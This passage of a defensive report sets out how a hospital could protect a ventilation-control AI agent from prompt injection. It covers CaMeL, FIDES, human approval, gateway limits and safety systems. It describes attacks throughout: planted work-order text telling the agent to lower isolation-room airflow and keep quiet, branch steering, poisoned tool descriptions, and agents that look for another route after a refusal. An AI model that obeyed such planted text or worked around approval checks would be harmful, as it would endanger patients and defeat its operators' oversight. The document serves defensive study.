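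Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain. Ordinary software fills in the contents when it runs the tool. The privileged model therefore can't react to anything in the untrusted text unless the quarantined model's answer is in a form that is safe for the privileged model to see.

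In the code-then-execute pattern, the agent writes a program that can call tools, send text to a quarantined model and branch on conditions. This allows more varied work than a fixed list of calls, but the agent has to plan in advance for whatever the program might encounter. Planted text can still alter the content that the program passes along.

Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions in the user's own message. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's request into a database query, then delete the request from the model's context before the model writes the quote. This removes any text meant to make the model offer a large discount, but also any legitimate detail that the query left out.

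Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten example applications. The one closest to the hospital agent is an e-mail and calendar assistant, for which they suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute.

### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and records where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

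Suppose a hospital technician tells the agent to raise the airflow in the room named in today's filter work order, and to order the filter from the usual supplier. A CaMeL-style system would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the technician's request and the list of tools, but not the work order. It writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the work order and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
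3. The program passes the work order to the quarantined model, which returns a room number and a part number.
4. The interpreter stores both answers as variables and tags them as coming from the work order. The privileged model doesn't see them.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

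The program might look like this:

```
order = read_work_order("today's filter job")
room  = quarantined_model("Which room needs the filter?", order, RoomNumber)
part  = quarantined_model("Which filter does it need?", order, PartNumber)
change_airflow(room, "raise")
send_order("usual supplier", part, "Deliver to the facilities office")
```

The tags matter because separating the two models isn't enough. If the program took the supplier's address from the work order, a stranger could put his own address there, and the program, running exactly as written, would send the order to him. With tags, the interpreter can reject the address because it came from untrusted text.

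*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a critique written for companies, argues against writing these programs in Python because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a language designed for security. CaMeL's restricted Python already addresses part of this objection by leaving out some difficult features, such as open-ended loops.

### Labels and policies in FIDES

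Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would break the rules for those labels. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it.

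When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if both pieces were trusted, and only people who could read both may read it:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In the hospital, the rule would work as follows.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's work order | Untrusted | Facilities staff, the contractor |
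| Occupancy history | Trusted | Facilities staff, security staff |
| Note based on both | Untrusted | Facilities staff |

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used for an answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. A single outside e-mail would then make everything the model wrote afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES uses variables to hide data from the planning model, but only data that would make the context's label stricter. The model can still read everything else.

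FIDES also plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program first. The FIDES planning model can read a variable's contents, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the agent may then be unable to use its consequential tools.

FIDES enforces two basic policies. One permits a consequential action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The other permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy stops a hijacked agent from sending data to unauthorized recipients, though it doesn't prevent prompt injection.

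FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may accept it where it would reject a paragraph. A choice among 400 rooms carries at most log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main evaluation because most of the test tasks didn't need them, so their results provide little evidence of how well restricting answers works.

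### A policy for the hospital

The hospital wants a work order to be able to supply a room number or a part number, but not to choose the action or the recipient. In pseudocode, the policy could be:

```
before change_airflow(room, direction):
    allow only if trusted(this_call) and trusted(direction)
              and is_room_number(room)       # may come from a work order
              and room in rooms_open_to(user)

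before send_order(recipient, part, notes):
    allow only if trusted(this_call) and trusted(recipient)
              and is_part_number(part)       # may come from a work order
              and recipient in readers(notes)
```

Here `trusted` is true only if nothing untrusted contributed to the value or decision, and `rooms_open_to(user)` lists the rooms whose airflow the user may change. The technician's list contains treatment rooms but no isolation rooms.

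Suppose the work order contains the stranger's paragraph about lowering the airflow in isolation room 12 and keeping quiet about it. Only the quarantined model reads that paragraph, and the program uses it only to get a room number, so its worst possible output is 12. It can't change "raise" to "lower", because "raise" came from the technician's request. The interpreter then finds that room 12 is not on the technician's list and denies the call.

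A paragraph with a request for the pharmacy's night-time occupancy would fail too. The program gives the quarantined model only the work order, so the model has no occupancy data to leak. If a badly written program put such data in the notes, the last line of the policy would stop the order because the supplier isn't a permitted reader.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, using GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

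That zero depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scorer recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them. Across all the agents, the discounted cases included some where planted text changed the wording of a message but not the agent's actions, which a hospital might count as attacks.

The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

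| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policies alone secured the ordinary agent, but they stopped it from finishing most of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES's variables made it possible to finish some of those tasks. They did not help with travel tasks, where the policies already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o struggled to use variables correctly.

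Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies. But it completed about 50 per cent of tasks, averaged equally over the four environments, while an unprotected agent completed about 84 per cent. Better models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's developers, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because an owner who can't rule out prompt injection has to make the agent ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent using o3-mini could finish without asking anyone. The ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent, the ordinary agent with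 labels and policies 35.5 per cent, and FIDES 50.1 per cent.

Their own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1 per cent. It extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can choose steps the policies allow. It can also prompt a person to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. An e-mail listing ten jobs then needs one approval instead of ten, but the person must be sure that none of the jobs is an attacker's, because everything in the e-mail becomes trusted.

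On a second benchmark, in which agents used copies of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without asking for any approvals. Against an ordinary agent, between 14.6 and 61.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and site. But the users' only requests were to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do both without reading the untrusted text. No people took part in either test. The researchers counted the approvals each agent would have needed and assumed a person would answer correctly.

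In *AutoDojo*, an independent comparison, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL, against an adaptive attack program whose only feedback was whether each attempt had worked. The filter PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive program got past it 28.0 per cent of the time. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

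The program had only six rounds to improve each attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better against the filters. More rounds of rewording shouldn't help much against CaMeL, because its policies don't depend on how an attack is worded. Kolluri and colleagues add that defences like CaMeL use more tokens than filters or training do, so each task costs more to run.

### When the document determines the task

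CaMeL can write a program for "order the filter in today's work order" before anyone opens the work order, but not for "deal with today's work orders", because the steps in that task depend on what the work orders contain.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this second kind, covering shopping, programming and daily life. For example, an agent might find at the checkout that it has to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so the fact that no attack on it succeeded means little. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o completed 53.3 per cent of the tasks.

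Li and colleagues designed every task to require both replanning and a helpful instruction from a third party, which CaMeL forbids, so the result shows only that CaMeL can't do this kind of work. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this sort of replanning. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition, tasks whose steps or final answer depend on the data, and find that these make up 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks but 43.8 per cent of its banking tasks. The hospital would have to go through its own work orders to find out how common such tasks are there.

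Li and colleagues consider training the model a more practical defence. In their tests, Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 53.4 per cent of tasks under attack, and 9.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Those attacks were fixed, however, and Nasr and colleagues broke the same defence with adaptive ones.

Tasks that let a document determine what the agent does are also the most dangerous for an unprotected agent. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on requests such as "do everything on my to-do list". They succeeded at most 63.9 per cent of the time when the user named the action. The attacker's text doesn't have to look like an instruction if the user has already asked the agent to do whatever the list says.

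The hospital can allow a little of this flexibility by letting the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "order a filter", "raise the airflow in a treatment room" and "ask an engineer". A malicious work order could still make the model choose the wrong one, so the hospital should list only actions that would be safe at any time.

Another approach is to write a program with a branch for everything the agent might find. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of the most advanced models, which is of some use but would frustrate most users. Three of the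 researchers work for AI Sequrity Company, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee that untrusted text won't make an agent violate its policies. A patient's safety still depends on what those policies allow and whether the data is true.

#### False data in the right form

Suppose an engineer who is allowed to change the airflow in isolation rooms makes the same request as the technician. The malicious work order causes the quarantined model to return "room 12", and this time every check passes. The agent increases the air supply to the isolation room, which weakens the pressure difference that protects the corridor. The stranger caused this with a false room number, without getting an instruction past the interpreter.

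Foerster and colleagues call a similar attack branch steering. For example, an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent's program has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website while still following its program. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click can mean anything, whereas a command like "Raise the airflow in room 12" has a fixed meaning, which gives the hospital more to check.

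One solution is to accept sensitive values only from the user. ROPE admits such a value only if it can trace the value back to the user's request. Under this rule, the engineer would have to type the room number herself, which is less convenient, but the work order could no longer redirect the agent to another room. Ma and colleagues, some of whom developed ROPE, report that it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in their tests.

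#### Users, tools and models that the design trusts

Both designs assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If the engineer asks for less air in room 12, the agent treats her request as legitimate, even if she is mistaken or malicious, or has pasted in text from a stranger's e-mail. A supplier who hides instructions in a tool's description bypasses the labels, because the planning model reads that description as trusted text. Labels also don't help if the planning model misunderstands an honest request and writes the wrong program.

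#### Wrong labels and policies

The hospital has to decide which data to trust, and it can easily get this wrong. Costa and colleagues marked a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but the hospital doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. If it trusts the "room" field of its work-order system, for example, and contractors can edit that field, malicious text entered there will be labeled as trusted.

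FIDES also treats the user's request as public by default. If a nurse mentions a patient's diagnosis when she reports a stuffy room, the policy on recipients wouldn't stop the agent from repeating the diagnosis to a supplier. The hospital would have to change that default to prevent this.

Policies can also miss problems that develop over several steps, because CaMeL checks each tool call on its own. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. The hospital could require that any program that lowers an isolation room's extract airflow must later restore it:

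Always(lowered(room) ⇒ Eventually(restored(room)))

CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of its possible paths, and a checking tool searches them for one that breaks the rule. If the program didn't restore the airflow when the new filter didn't fit, the check would find that path and prompt the planning model to fix the program. The check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops. It examines only the program, so it can't show whether the fan will respond to the command.

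#### Misleading answers and indirect leaks

FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless, so a malicious work order could still make the agent tell a nurse that an isolation room is ready when it isn't. The hospital could keep untrusted text out of such replies, or at least show the nurse that the statement came from a contractor.

An agent can also reveal a secret through its actions. If it orders a certain filter only when an infectious patient arrives, the supplier can work out when such a patient has arrived, even though the order contains no patient data. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly but not this kind of inference. They consider preventing it impractical because it would mean banning too many actions.

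### Use in products

There is little public evidence that any company has put a complete system like CaMeL or FIDES into a widely used product. Kolluri and colleagues write that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot rely on people to confirm consequential actions. For example, Copilot's chat assistant in the code editor Visual Studio Code can read information on its own but asks the user before running other tools.

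Parts of the approach are already in products. Google's fixed rules on which tools Gemini may use in sequence limit the agent without having to recognise an attack, though rules on sequence alone don't track where each value came from. Developers can also build on existing code. Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial, and Nikolaou and colleagues built their extension on the CaMeL software.

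A hospital that wants such an agent now would probably have to commission one, starting with routine jobs whose steps it can write down, such as ordering filters. Its staff would have to provide the labels and policies, because they know which fields contractors can edit and which rooms must never get more supply air.

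## Human approval and automatic safety limits

A CaMeL-style policy doesn't establish whether it is safe to send more air into isolation room 12 while an infectious patient is inside. To catch that kind of mistake, the hospital can have a person approve the command, or set limits in ordinary software and equipment that apply regardless of what the agent requests. CISA recommends both for AI that influences control systems.

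### What counts as approval

People use the term "human in the loop" for anything from a pop-up box to a weekly log review. Approval protects a patient only if a suitable person sees the exact action before it happens, has the time and information to judge it, and can refuse it.

| Question | Approval that could protect the isolation room | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The ventilation engineer on duty | Whoever has the app open |
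| What does she see? | The command itself, the present pressure, and whether a patient is in the room | "Allow this action?" |
| When does she see it? | Before the command reaches the controller | In a summary the next morning |
| How long does she have? | Long enough to check; no answer means no change | Ten seconds, after which the change goes ahead |
| What can she do? | Refuse, and stop the agent from trying another way | Postpone the request |

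Real prompts are often closer to the right-hand column. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

The hospital should have ordinary software read the command and describe it to the engineer. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can describe a cut in extract airflow as routine filter work. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its programming agent, Claude Code, where an automatic checker can approve actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

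Refusing one command may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents typically look for another route after a refusal. If an engineer refuses to let the agent slow the extract fan, the agent might increase the supply air instead, which would affect the pressure in much the same way. Claude Code's checker stops the agent and alerts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. For an isolation room, one refusal could suspend all of the agent's access to that room's controls.

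### How often people approve what they should refuse

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 requests in 100 were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether they are paying attention, researchers have to test them with dangerous requests.

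Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one approval request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

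The testers weren't risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than an engineer would be with her own building. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the checker the default. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

The published counts also show that the testers added little protection beyond the checker. The checker alone would have stopped 937 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, which would have raised the total to 943. If they had been as likely to refuse these commands as any others, they would have refused about 16. A hospital therefore can't estimate the protection from two checks by assuming that they fail independently.

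In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved these seven actions in 96 of 238 decisions, or 40.3 per cent. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Without that call, the rate falls to 32 per cent.

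These people refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. Each saw only 18 requests, in plain language that named the data, the recipient or the amount of money. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the small number of requests and the plain wording helped.

Automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output, can lead people to act on bad advice or miss problems that the machine doesn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

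Other studies suggest that automation bias is weaker than this. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9.0 per cent of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer.

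A ventilation engineer reviewing requests at her own hospital is more like those experts, so she would probably do better than Anthropic's testers on her first request of the day. These studies provide less evidence about how well she would do on her fiftieth. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so managers shouldn't take it as a sign that staff trust the agent.

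Many users eventually stop checking the actions an agent asks them to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, no one reviewed the agent's actions, for instance because the user had turned off approval prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

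### Forty requests an hour

Suppose the hospital agent asks for approval before every action and makes 40 requests an hour, or about 6.7 every ten minutes. Operators in refinery and power station control rooms have long dealt with a similar problem, because they must attend to each alarm. The American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, set targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. The table gives those targets as summarised in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021).

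| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|
| About 1 on average | Target |
| About 2 on average | Sub-optimal |
| More than 2 on average | Poor |
| More than 10 | Alarm flood: more than the operator can manage |

The trade magazine Chemical Engineering also gives 12 alarms an hour as the long-term maximum. Forty requests an hour is more than three times that. These targets apply to large plants with a central control room. They come from the third edition of the EEMUA guide, which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has since replaced.

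An alarm usually takes longer to deal with than a request. The IChemE Safety Centre allows an operator about ten minutes to work out what is wrong, correct it and see the readings recover. An engineer could approve a filter order in seconds, but to judge a change in an isolation room, she would have to check the pressure, the work order and the patient list. At 40 requests an hour, she has 90 seconds for each if she does nothing else.

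Control rooms themselves often miss these targets. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 900 to 2,000 in various industries. Those plants kept running, so overloading operators doesn't lead straight to an accident. But operators may be unable to use the alarms in an emergency. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE.

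A simple formula gives the number of harmful actions that still go ahead:

harmful actions carried out = *N* × *h* × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of requests, *h* is the share that are harmful and *d* is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. At 40 requests an hour, an eight-hour shift brings 320. If one in a thousand is harmful and nobody reviews them, a harmful action goes ahead about once every 3.1 shifts. With a reviewer who refuses 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, that falls to once every 3.6 shifts, and with one who refuses 90 per cent, to once every 31. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but the comparison between reviewers doesn't depend on it.

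### Which actions to send to a person

The hospital can give its engineer more time to think by asking her to approve fewer actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise owners to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would cause serious harm. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. The owner or designer must decide which actions need approval, because an agent given that choice can act without asking.

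Irreversible actions should be the first to require human approval. An action is irreversible if staff can't undo its consequences, even if they can restore the setting it changed. An engineer can cancel a filter order the next day, but nobody can recall patient data once it has been sent to an outsider's server. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether staff could recover from an action.

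Unusual actions are also worth reviewing, such as a first order from a new supplier or a ventilation change at three in the morning. Software can find these by comparing each request with past records. An attacker who knows this will try to make requests look ordinary, so a familiar kind of request may still be malicious.

Far-reaching actions affect many rooms or people at once. The hospital has to count the total affected across commands, because an agent can change 60 rooms through 60 small commands. A rule might let the agent adjust four treatment rooms an hour and send the request for a fifth to the engineer.

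The hospital can also ask the engineer to approve a whole plan at once. For a filter change, the engineer might allow the agent to lower the extract airflow in room 12 between two and three o'clock on Tuesday, while the room is empty, and then restore it. The building's software would reject any command outside that plan. People seem to read plans more closely than individual requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a plan gives a programmer more to disagree with.

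Rules set in advance help only if they allow or block actions without asking a person. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that these rules referred to them. They blocked less overreach than the people who had decided on every action. The hospital's managers will therefore have to choose "never" for some commands, such as switching off an isolation room's alarm.

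### Limits that hold whatever the agent asks

A gateway between the agent and the building management system can reject dangerous commands, whatever the agent's reason for sending them. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for small network gateways. Language models propose which defences to switch on during an attack. A fixed program then chooses only from a catalogue of ten defences and rejects combinations that conflict or need too much computing power. In tests, it never activated a conflicting combination. Manipulated network traffic can distort the proposals, but the program still can't choose a defence outside the catalogue. The experiment didn't involve pumps or fans, and the system's guarantee assumes that the catalogue and the rules are correct.

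For the hospital's ventilation, the gateway could apply this rule:

accept(*u*) only if *L* ≤ *u* ≤ *H* and |*u* − *u*₁₀| ≤ *r* and *S*(*u*, *x*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *u* is the full set of airflow settings that the room would have after the command, including those that the command leaves alone.
- *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest values that the hospital allows for each setting.
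- *u*₁₀ is the set of values from ten minutes earlier, and *r* is the largest change allowed in that time. With this comparison, an agent can't get round the limit by making many small changes in quick succession.
- *x* is the state of the plant, such as the pressure in the room and whether a patient is there. The gateway reads it from sources that the agent can't alter.
- *S* is a condition that the settings and the state must satisfy together.

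#### The isolation room

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that room 12 may receive between 500 and 900 cubic metres of supply air an hour, and its extract fan may remove between 700 and 1,100. No setting may change by more than 50 cubic metres an hour in any ten minutes. The room now receives 700 and the fan removes 900, so the other 200 flows in from the corridor.

A hijacked agent now raises the supply and lowers the extract as fast as the rule permits.

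| Minutes | Supply | Extract | Extract minus supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 900 | 200 |
| 10 | 750 | 850 | 100 |
| 20 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 40 | 900 | 700 | −200 |

Every value is within its range, and no setting changes faster than the rate limit allows. But after 20 minutes the pressure difference between the room and the corridor is gone, and after 40 minutes air flows from the room into the corridor. The rate limit gives someone time to notice the change but doesn't prevent the airflow from reversing.

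The condition *S* has to cover the two settings together. The hospital could require the extract to exceed the supply by at least 150 whenever a patient may be in the room. The gateway would then accept a supply of 750 with an extract of 900, but reject the next command, which lowers the extract to 850. This rule would also force the agent to make harmless changes in a safe order. For example, to raise both airflows by 50 from those accepted settings, the agent would have to raise the extract first.

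A strict version of this condition could block recovery from a fault. If a fault had already reduced the difference to 50, the gateway would reject a command that raised it to 100, because 100 is still too low. The rule therefore needs an exception for changes that improve the difference. It should also treat a room as occupied when occupancy data is missing.

The calculation assumes that the airflow readings are correct and that nobody has opened a window. A separate pressure gauge checks the result directly. CISA advises operators to compare AI output with alternative sensors and with what people can see, hear and feel. The separate gauge should have its own wiring and preferably a different design, since two identical gauges may drift in the same way.

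If the gauge shows too little pressure difference for a minute, the local controller can ignore the agent's settings and return to fixed ones, say 600 for supply and 1,000 for extract. It should also sound an alarm. CISA wants every process that uses AI to have such a way back to ordinary automation or manual control. Manual control works only if someone still knows how to run the fans, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose that skill, so the hospital would need to practise running them manually.

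### Google's cooling system

Google used layered checks of this kind before language-model agents were common. From 2016, a system that it developed with DeepMind, its AI research company, recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. In August 2018, the companies announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a newer version was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

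1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had little confidence, and any that broke safety constraints written by the data centres' operators.
4. It sent the best remaining actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them.

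Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the plant then went back to its ordinary rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, although it had deliberately limited the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle.

Others have since tried similar control outside Google. Jim Gao, who worked on Google's system, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. The generative model in *Office-in-the-Loop* similarly set temperatures, but it also took occupants' comments as input.

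Google's 2018 system read only sensor data, so an attacker could not plant written instructions in it. Its safety record therefore doesn't show how an agent that reads work orders would behave. But the hospital can copy the second check, in the local control system, because that check tests only the numbers it receives, regardless of what produced them.

### Sending data out with no way back in

The hospital could also let the agent see the ventilation data without giving it any route to the controls. CISA prefers designs in which the operational technology (OT) network sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection into that network.

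A firewall can block connections that don't start inside the OT network, but most ordinary connections still carry replies back in. A data diode physically removes the return path. A light source on the OT side sends data along an optical fibre to the office side, which has only a light detector, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software does. Because the receiver can't send a request for lost readings, the sender has to repeat its data or add codes that let the receiver repair errors.

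With a diode in place, the hospital agent would work from a copy of the sensor history. It could still find that a filter is clogged and recommend more airflow. An engineer would then enter the new setting at a building management system terminal. A hijacked agent couldn't slow the extract fan, even with a stolen password, unless it found another connection. Many buildings have one, such as a maintenance supplier's remote login.

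The diode doesn't keep the exported data secret or stop bad advice. If the engineer types in 40 recommendations an hour without checking them, bad advice can still reach the control system through her. Fixing a stuffy room would also have to wait until someone is on duty.

### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system is a separate control system used only to bring equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. It has its own sensors, controller and actuators. In a boiler, for instance, the ordinary controller regulates the pressure, and the safety system cuts off the fuel if the pressure still rises past a limit.

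Engineers describe the benefit of a protection as the factor by which it reduces risk. A protection that fails in one dangerous event out of ten reduces the risk by a factor of 10. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a person must answer counts as a safety instrumented system if it reduces risk by a factor of more than 10. The standard BS EN 61511 allows a person to be part of such a system.

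Anthropic's testers let 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands through, reducing their number by a factor of only about 1.2. The automatic checker reduced it by a factor of about 9. The comparison with alarms is rough because judging a line of code is a different task from answering an alarm, but a pop-up on a busy engineer's screen clearly falls far short of a safety function. HSE expects each alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. An approval request could meet the same conditions only if requests were rare and the engineer had a procedure for judging them.

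Turning off both fans in an isolation room would be unsafe because it would remove the pressure difference. The hospital would need a small separate controller that runs the extract fan at full speed and cuts the supply to its minimum. The agent should not have access to it. CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

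#### The Triton attack

A safety system may not limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, because attackers can compromise the safety system too. The best-known example is the Triton attack of 2017. Attackers got into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the workstation that engineers used to program its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. They installed the Triton malware, which could rewrite the controllers' programs. Each controller had a physical key switch to prevent such changes, but staff had left it in the programming position.

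The plant shut down twice that summer. The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant unit investigated, found that safety controllers had stopped the process when a check comparing the programs on their redundant processors failed. FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. In 2022, US prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute.

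The controllers worked as designed and nobody was hurt, partly because the attackers made a mistake. If the new program had passed the check, the safety system might have appeared normal while ignoring a dangerous pressure. The attackers also had access to the ordinary control system, so they might then have raised the pressure themselves.

Safety systems therefore limit damage only while they stay separate from whatever has gone wrong. The plant's safety controllers were separate devices, but an intruder could reach them over the network. At the hospital, engineers would have to keep the agent off the computer that programs the safety controller, leave the controller's key in the running position and set an alarm to go off if anyone turns it. Attackers remain interested in safety controllers, and the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers covered some safety models.

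### Harm within the limits

Even a safety system that nobody has tampered with acts only when its limit is reached. In the PLCBench heating tests, AI agents held the temperature high enough to cause harm but too low to set off the automatic trip. Engineers can move a limit closer to the point of harm, but each move closer causes more false alarms and unnecessary shutdowns.

Limits on individual readings can miss harm that builds up over time. Suppose the hospital allows wards to reach 26°C, and an agent with orders to save energy holds them there through three weeks of summer. The temperature never exceeds the limit, yet frail patients may become ill. A nurse walking through the ward would notice the heat on the first evening. The hospital could also limit how many hours a ward may spend above 24°C, but someone would have to think of that limit first.

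Some harm appears only when many systems act together. If 10,000 buildings turn up their cooling at the same moment, each can stay within its own allowed range while the grid loses its reserve. A gateway in one building can't detect that, so the vendor's software or the grid operator has to enforce the limit.

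## Whether agents should have this access at all

Governments advise operators to keep AI agents away from most sensitive data and critical controls, but have not banned such access. They set out this position mainly in two documents.

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, signed the December 2025 principles on AI in operational technology. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because a model can produce a plausible but false answer. That objection would remain even if prompt injection were solved. For other kinds of control, the agencies want operators to ask first whether established technology would do the job, and to limit what AI does without a person involved.

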